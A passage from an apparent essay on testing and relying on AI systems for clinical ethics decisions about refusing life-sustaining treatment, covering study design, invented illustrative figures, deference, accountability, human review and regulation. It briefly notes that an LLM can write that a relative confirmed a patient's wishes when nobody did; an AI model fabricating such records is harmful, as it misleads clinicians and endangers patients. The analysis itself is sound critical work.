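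The ECQAT measures the quality of a consultation's written record, not of the consultation itself. Magnus asks whether documentation is a valid way to assess the whole consultation or only one aspect of it, and this doubt is stronger when a machine writes the record. A consultant who writes that a patient's wife confirmed his wishes has normally spoken to her, but an LLM can produce the same sentence when nobody has. The ECQAT is therefore a reasonable measure of written reasons if somebody checks the facts in the record, but the study still needs separate scores for verdict and process.

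### Reporting results by patient group

Suppose 1,000 patients include 100 who need an interpreter. Doctors decide rightly for 85% of both groups. The machine decides rightly for 92% of those who speak the hospital's language and 62% of those who don't:

| | Doctors | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| 900 patients who need no interpreter | 765 right (85%) | 828 right (92%) |
| 100 patients who need an interpreter | 85 right (85%) | 62 right (62%) |
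| All patients | 850 right (85%) | 890 right (89%) |

The machine does better overall, so a study that published only the last row would support using it even for the patients it serves worst. Researchers should name the groups in the protocol, including at least age, disability, language, ethnicity and religion, and publish the number of patients in each, because the machine can look safe for a small group by chance. For example, finding no errors among 10 disabled patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to 26%.

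### Running the machine silently

Once a machine has done well on past cases, the next step is to run it beside live consultations without showing its advice to anyone treating the patient. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* comes close to this set-up, although its questions were medical. Researchers gave two LLMs the ordinary registration details of consenting patients before the specialists met to discuss their cases. The models ran on the clinic's own computers, which would also suit ethics consultations, where private family matters often come up.

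Running the machine silently on live cases exposes problems that don't show up in past cases. The note recording a refusal may arrive a day late, or the supplier may update the model halfway through. Problems like these lead to lower accuracy on live cases than on past ones, or to a growing share of cases with no usable answer. If a hospital skips this step and shows consultants the advice at once, they may start to follow it. They will then agree with the machine more often, and nobody will be able to tell whether that is because the advice was right or because they were swayed by it.

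If the machine's output indicates that doctors are about to ventilate a competent patient who has refused ventilation, it would be wrong for researchers to withhold it until the study ends. The protocol should assign someone outside the treating team to read the outputs and step in when a grave error looks likely. The study can still score the verdicts that both sides recorded before that person stepped in.

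Even a flawless silent phase would not show whether the advice changes what doctors do. Craig Klugman told Kusterbeck that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has put a note in the patient's chart. Measuring the effect on doctors requires a trial in which randomly chosen wards receive the advice and the others don't.

Most of these stages have reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must disclose, such as the version of the model and how people used its output. TRIPOD-LLM covers evaluations of LLMs in health care, DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies of AI in live use, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI covers their results. Mitsuyama and colleagues followed the applicable TRIPOD-LLM items and published the models' versions, settings and query dates, so other researchers can see what they did. The guidelines don't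 define what is morally right, so a study can meet every item and still have a bad answer key.

### A mixed result

Suppose several hospitals run the silent phase on 400 consecutive decisions about life-sustaining treatment for patients who lack capacity. The researchers can establish what 120 of the patients wanted, either from a directive that turned up later or from the patients themselves after they recovered. A grave error is a verdict to treat against a clear and valid advance refusal, or to withhold treatment that the patient had clearly asked for. All the figures are invented.

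| Measure | Machine | Ethics service | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with an independent panel | 352 of 400 (88%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | +8 points (3 to 13) |
| Estimated QALYs per patient | 2.4 | 2.1 | +0.3 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Match with the patient's known wishes | 84 of 120 (70%) | 102 of 120 (85%) | −15 points (−25 to −5) |
| Grave errors | 6 of 400 | 2 of 400 | Too few to compare |

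The machine beat the ethics service on two of the three main measures, but that doesn't show it was better overall, because the measures are related and not equally important. The researchers should look at the machine's 36 mismatches with patients' wishes. Suppose that in 30 of them it recommended treatment the patient would have refused, while the service's 18 mismatches were split evenly between recommending unwanted treatment and advising against wanted treatment. Then the machine leans towards treating people, which also helps to explain its lead in QALYs, since a year of life counts in the total even if the patient didn't want it. The panel may lean the same way. The QALYs are also only estimates, because nobody acted on the machine's verdicts.

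The difference in grave errors could easily be luck. If the eight errors fell in eight different cases, a split at least as uneven as six to two would happen 29% of the time between equally good decision-makers. But the machine still made more of them, so it fails a test that requires it to make no more than the service. The strongest conclusion the study supports is something like this:

> In 400 consecutive decisions about life-sustaining treatment for patients without capacity, this version of the model agreed with an independent panel more often than the hospitals' ethics services did, and it chose options with a higher estimated benefit. Where researchers could establish the patient's wishes, the model followed them less often than the services did, mostly because it recommended treatment the patient would have refused. The study does not show that the model's decisions were ethically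 better, and it was too small to compare rates of grave error.

The company would be wrong to claim that the machine is better for the other 280 patients, whose wishes nobody knows, even though it leads on every remaining measure. The machine recommends unwanted treatment to patients whose wishes came to light, so it probably does the same to the others, but nobody can count those errors.

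## Deciding whether to rely on a machine that scores better

Suppose that in a fair comparison covering 1,000 consecutive refusals of life-sustaining treatment in several hospitals, a machine gets 70 wrong and the doctors get 150 wrong. (These figures are invented.) The machine makes no more serious errors than the doctors do and does at least as well for every group of patients. A hospital still has to decide how far to rely on it, because the comparison tested one version of the machine on one kind of case, when nobody's treatment depended on its judgments.

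### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. Trusting someone, as many philosophers use the word, also means counting on a person who has to answer for letting you down. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) gives the example of a burglar who relies on a homeowner to go out at nine on Monday because he has noticed that she does so every week. He doesn't trust her the way a man in chronic pain trusts his doctor of 15 years.

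Hatherley argues that a machine can be reliable but not trustworthy. Trust involves believing that the other person has goodwill towards you, and a machine has no motives. Trust also involves thinking that the other person *ought* to do what you trust them to do, so that blame makes sense if they don't. If a program's mistake kills a patient, people blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital. Hatherley fears that patients will lose something valuable if doctors have to defer to machines.

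Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies in effect that the complaint doesn't matter, and compares it to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving you back. He argues that patients mostly want the machine to be accurate and consistent, and that if it performs better than doctors all things considered, doctors ought to follow it. He adds that on at least one account of trust, Mark Coeckelbergh's, a machine is trustworthy if people believe it will do what it is supposed to do.

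Mainz is right that a lack of goodwill is no reason to prefer worse decisions. But goodwill is useful when a case is unlike any the decision-maker has seen. A good doctor will often sense that the case is beyond her ability and ask for help, because she cares what happens to the patient. A hospital can't count on a machine to do that, so its staff have to watch for such cases themselves.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) uses a third definition, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while checking it less. It concludes that regulatory approval and good published results never justify, by themselves, relying on the output for an individual patient. That seems too strong, since doctors rely on blood tests for much the same reasons. But good results in a study don't show whether this patient differs from the people studied, so the doctor needs to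 check that.

The people who build, buy and supervise the machine can be trustworthy in Hatherley's sense. *Between map and maze* cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that we should aim to make institutions trustworthy rather than encourage people to trust more.

### The case for deferring

If the hospital leaves these decisions to its doctors, they will get about 80 more wrong per 1,000 than the machine would. Some patients will receive treatment they refused, and others will die because a doctor honoured a refusal they were too confused to make. A hospital that knows this needs a good reason to keep leaving the decisions to its doctors. Anderson and Anderson (2019) make a similar argument about detecting cancer in *How Should AI Be Developed, Validated, and Implemented in Patient Care?* They think what matters most is that the program succeeds more often than human pathologists, provided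 it has learned from a diverse group of patients.

It is less clear how completely doctors should defer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) contrasts two views. Under preemptionism, the user sets aside his own reasons and adopts the machine's verdict, since mixing in a less reliable judgment risks lowering accuracy. Under the total evidence view, which Lange prefers, the user treats the verdict as a strong reason and weighs it together with his own reasons.

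Suppose the doctors and the machine disagree in 200 of the 1,000 cases, and the machine is right in 140 of these.

| Who decides | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 850 |
| Machine alone | 930 |
| Machine, but doctors override it 50 times and are right in 15 | 910 |
| Machine, but doctors override it 50 times and are right in 30 | 940 |

Overriding the machine improves the overall results only if doctors are right in more than half of the cases where they override it. They are right in only 30% of all disagreements, so overriding it will do more harm than good unless they can tell when they know better.

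Lange suggests four grounds for not deferring to the machine: the case is outside the area where it has a proven record, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the machine probably didn't use. For example, a nurse may have heard the patient change his mind an hour ago and not yet written it down. Lange warns that users may wrongly assume that such a successful machine already accounts for everything.

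The argument for deferring to the machine applies only to cases for which the study had a defensible answer key. In disputed cases, nobody knows which decision-maker is worse.

### Accepting a moral view without the reasons

Most people will accept a physicist's word that there are more than four phases of matter, but it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor said so. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) summarises philosophers' objections that this kind of deference limits moral growth, adds nothing to a community's moral thinking, is inauthentic, and isn't how a virtuous person behaves.

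These objections mostly concern the person who defers. A doctor's moral growth matters, but a patient shouldn't have to endure a ventilator he refused so that his doctor can develop morally. Doctors already defer in other ways, as when a junior doctor on a night shift follows a policy on refusals that she has never thought through.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the patient. A doctor who doesn't understand the reason for a verdict can't tell when that reason has stopped applying. Gundersen and Bærøe add that doctors who recommend something they can't explain are asking patients for blind trust, which is another form of paternalism.

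Landes and colleagues suggest that the doctor judge the argument the machine gives for its verdict instead of simply trusting the verdict. A sound argument is a good reason to accept a verdict, even if the machine didn't use that argument to reach it. If the doctor finds the argument unconvincing, she should still reconsider the case, perhaps with a colleague, before overruling the machine, because it has the better record.

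### Nobody to answer for a wrong

Suppose a doctor follows the machine's advice and lets a man die who had wanted to live. She relied on a machine with a better record than her own, its designers built something that makes fewer mistakes than doctors, and the hospital chose the better option. The man's widow may find that everyone acted reasonably and nobody is to blame. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap.

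Careful doctors also make mistakes for which no one is to blame, so the problem isn't unique to machines. When such a mistake kills a patient, the patient's widow still needs an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that it won't happen to anyone else. A hospital can arrange these in advance by naming a person who must explain each decision, paying without proof of fault (as New Zealand does for many injuries caused by treatment), and giving someone the power to switch the machine off. These measures meet most of the objection that no one is to blame when a machine makes a mistake, though the widow will never get an apology from the machine itself.

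Naming a responsible doctor can itself be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controls. De Melo-Martín notes that a doctor may have to justify disagreeing with a machine's recommendation but not agreeing with it. Hospitals could ask for a written reason in both cases. They should hold a doctor responsible only if she had the time, information and authority to overrule the machine.

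### One set of values for every patient

In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) argues that medicine risks moving back towards paternalism if a system's value judgments are fixed and hidden. She was writing about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Suppose a program ranks treatments by expected survival. It will rank chemotherapy that adds four months first, even for a woman who mainly wants to feel well at her son's wedding in six weeks. She and her doctor may not realise that the ranking contains a value judgment.

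McDougall's remedy is a value-flexible system, which responds to each patient's values and goals and helps the doctor discuss them. METHAD had a simple version of this, a slider between a longer life and a better one. Such a system could do more for patients' autonomy than a hurried doctor who never asks what they want.

Value-flexibility suits choices about the patient's own life. It can't settle which of two patients gets a liver, since each would choose the values that favour their own case. A flexible system could also adopt the wrong person's values, such as those of a son who doesn't want his mother told she has cancer. Some values should stay fixed, such as respecting a competent patient's clear refusal of treatment, but the supplier should publish them.

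### Right but not legitimate

Even a correct rule for allocating organs can lack legitimacy. Schuster and Kilov imagine a public divided over whether a history of substance abuse should affect someone's place on a waiting list. If people debated the question and voted, the losers would have a political reason to accept the result even if they still thought it wrong.

Suppose researchers instead collect the public's judgments about many pairs of patients and train a machine on them. This is less democratic than it looks, because the participants don't know which policy they are helping to create, can't debate it beforehand, and can't tell afterwards how their answers affected it. Schuster and Kilov extend the criticism to two common ways of training LLMs: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns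 to follow written principles.

A national program that is biased against drinkers affects every drinker who needs a liver, whereas a surgeon with the same bias affects only his own patients. The program's rule works more like a law, so it needs the kind of justification a law needs, even though nobody votes on a surgeon's decisions either. The objection that nobody voted on the rule has less force against advice that a competent patient is free to ignore.

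Schuster and Kilov also argue that consent cannot make such a system legitimate if even one affected person has no good reason to accept its method. Few public rules would meet that standard. It would be more realistic for an accountable public body to debate and adopt a rule in plain words, and for the machine to apply it, with published tests and a right of appeal. The rule would probably be simpler than the pattern the machine had learned, so some of the machine's measured advantage might disappear, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison with humans.

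### Whether a human reviewer would catch the mistake

Many people hope to answer these objections by leaving the final decision to a doctor. That protects patients only if the doctor notices when the machine is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the supposed AI's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

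| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study was small and the AI was simulated, so hospitals may see different figures. But even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the errors. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adding explanations doesn't consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice.

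Doctors can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning with 50 physicians. The median score was 76% for those who could use an LLM and 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

All these studies are about diagnosis. The evidence on moral advice comes mainly from studies of the public. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some were told it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser,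 and half read the advice with its reasons removed. The table gives the share of the 1,269 participants in the analysis who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advice | When it favoured pushing | When it opposed pushing |
|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| From ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| From a moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| From a moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

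The direction of the advice had a large effect, but its source and the reasons had no clear effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

Landes and colleagues tested more ordinary dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or online for $300. In one experiment, 490 people first used an LLM that gave either sensible advice or nonsense, such as telling one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. All participants then read the same advice on the test dilemma, and it was just as persuasive to those who had received nonsense. In another experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice without reasons, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

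These results suggest that people might catch absurd moral advice but miss advice that is plausible but wrong. Doctors may do better than the public because they know the rules on consent, but they are also busier. A hospital can test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations in simulated cases and counting how many they catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

Reviewers also need something to check the machine against. Hanhart and Zohar describe a study of three radiology departments in one hospital, only one of which seriously questioned the AI's output. Its doctors could compare an unexplained mark with neighbouring slices of a chest scan, while another department had little to compare with a single X-ray of a hand. In an ethical case, a conversation with the patient serves the same purpose as the extra slices. A reviewer who reads only the machine's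 summary may never learn that it left out the patient's refusal.

### Four roles for the machine

The least powerful role is a silent check, in which the machine warns doctors only when they seem about to make a grave error. It doesn't have to decide better than they do, as long as it catches errors they would miss. The hospital needs to know how many it catches and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose doctors make 100 grave errors in 10,000 decisions, and the machine flags 70 of them along with 5% of the other decisions. That makes 495 false alarms, or about seven for every error caught, and staff may soon ignore all the warnings. They may also become less careful because they expect to be warned. Patients should know that a program reads their records for this purpose, and should get an explanation if a warning changes their care.

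When the machine is used as an adviser, it makes a recommendation in every case and a doctor or committee decides. Evidence for using it this way should come from a trial that compares the decisions people make with and without the advice, including cases where the advice is wrong. This role fails when people copy the machine or disregard it. Asking them to record their own verdict before seeing the advice would help, and would show how often they change their minds. The patient should hear that a program gave advice, what it recommended, and why the doctor agrees or disagrees.

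A machine could also decide first, with its verdict taking effect unless somebody appeals. The machine alone would then have to do better than people for every group of patients, and the hospital would need evidence that appeals correct its mistakes. If people appealed against 35 of the machine's 70 wrong verdicts and reviewers corrected 20, 50 would stand, still far fewer than the doctors' 150. But those remaining errors would fall mostly on people who can't appeal, such as unconscious patients without relatives, so the hospital should send their cases to a reviewer automatically. It should tell other patients, before the verdict takes effect, that a machine made it, on what grounds, and who can overturn it. No one should carry out a verdict that can't be undone while an appeal is open.

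When a machine is the sole decider, no human reviews its decision in time to change the result. American regulators set a precedent in diagnosis in 2018, when they authorised IDx-DR to read photographs of the retina without a doctor. But a specialist can examine a patient whom IDx-DR refers by mistake, whereas nobody can reverse a death after doctors switch off a ventilator. Ruling out a grave-error rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a grave error, and even that would not make a disputed decision legitimate. The role suits narrow tasks, such as finding the largest set of matches in a kidney exchange under criteria that people have agreed on. Patients should know the criteria before they join. The main danger is that an error continues until somebody outside the system notices it.

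### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Once these requirements take effect, developers will have to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override their output and stop them. Hospitals that use them will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

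The high-risk class includes programs for emergency triage and many medical devices that need outside certification. A program that advises on refusals might fall outside this class if it counts as neither diagnosing nor treating anyone, so a hospital shouldn't assume the Act covers every ethics adviser. The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent, but it is a serious obstacle to letting a machine decide alone. California bars health insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary based solely on an algorithm's decision.

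The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, and the UK's General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. Neither position ensures that a doctor can recognise a bad recommendation. A hospital could follow both and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything the machine recommends.

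### What can undo an earlier result

When suppliers update their models, a machine's moral advice can change. In December 2022, ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the question was worded. Krügel and colleagues report that a later version recognised the dilemma reliably and took neither side. That may be an improvement, but a study of the old version would not describe the new one.

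A hospital should therefore lock the model version in its contract and test each update before using it. If it keeps 5,000 old cases and an update changes the model's verdict in 2% of them, a panel has to mark only those 100 to see whether the score rose or fell. The hospital must not share the cases with the supplier, who could train the model on them. It also needs new cases, because old ones can't show how the update handles situations that have arisen since.

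A machine's better score may not hold for new kinds of case, even if the model never changes. A new drug may make a condition survivable, a country may legalise assisted dying, or a hospital may start admitting teenagers. The machine may answer as fluently as before, although nobody has tested it on such cases.

A machine used in many hospitals can also repeat the same error in all of them. Hanhart and Zohar cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a program for detecting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. As an ethical example, suppose 200 hospitals each treat five deaf patients a year who refuse treatment through an interpreter, and the machine misreads the interpreters' notes every time. It will get all 1,000 decisions wrong that year, while doctors with a 15% error rate would get about 150 wrong. Staff at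 each hospital see only five errors and may attribute them to chance, so hospitals need to pool their reports. But once somebody finds the fault, one correction can fix it in every hospital.

Doctors can also lose skill once they rely on the machine. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) lists loss of skill and single points of failure among the risks of medical AI. Each risk makes the other worse, because doctors who have stopped making these decisions may get more than 150 in 1,000 wrong when the machine breaks down.

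### When to rely on it and when to stop

A hospital has good reason to rely on the machine for a particular kind of case if:

- The version it will use has won a fair comparison on that kind of case, without more grave errors overall or worse results for any group.
- Patients' own values guide choices about their own lives, and a publicly adopted rule governs choices between patients.
- Reviewers can speak to the patient, have time to disagree, and catch most of the errors planted to test them.
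- Patients know what the machine does and can get a human review before anything irreversible happens.
- Named people must explain its decisions and can switch it off, and patients it harms get compensation without having to prove fault.

The hospital should suspend it, at least for the cases affected, if:

- The supplier has changed the model and nobody has tested the new version.
- The same grave error happens twice, or errors cluster in one group of patients.
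- Reviewers almost never disagree with it and start to miss planted errors.
- The law, the treatments or the patients have changed since the comparison.
- Nobody can give a patient or family a reason for its verdict that would justify the decision.
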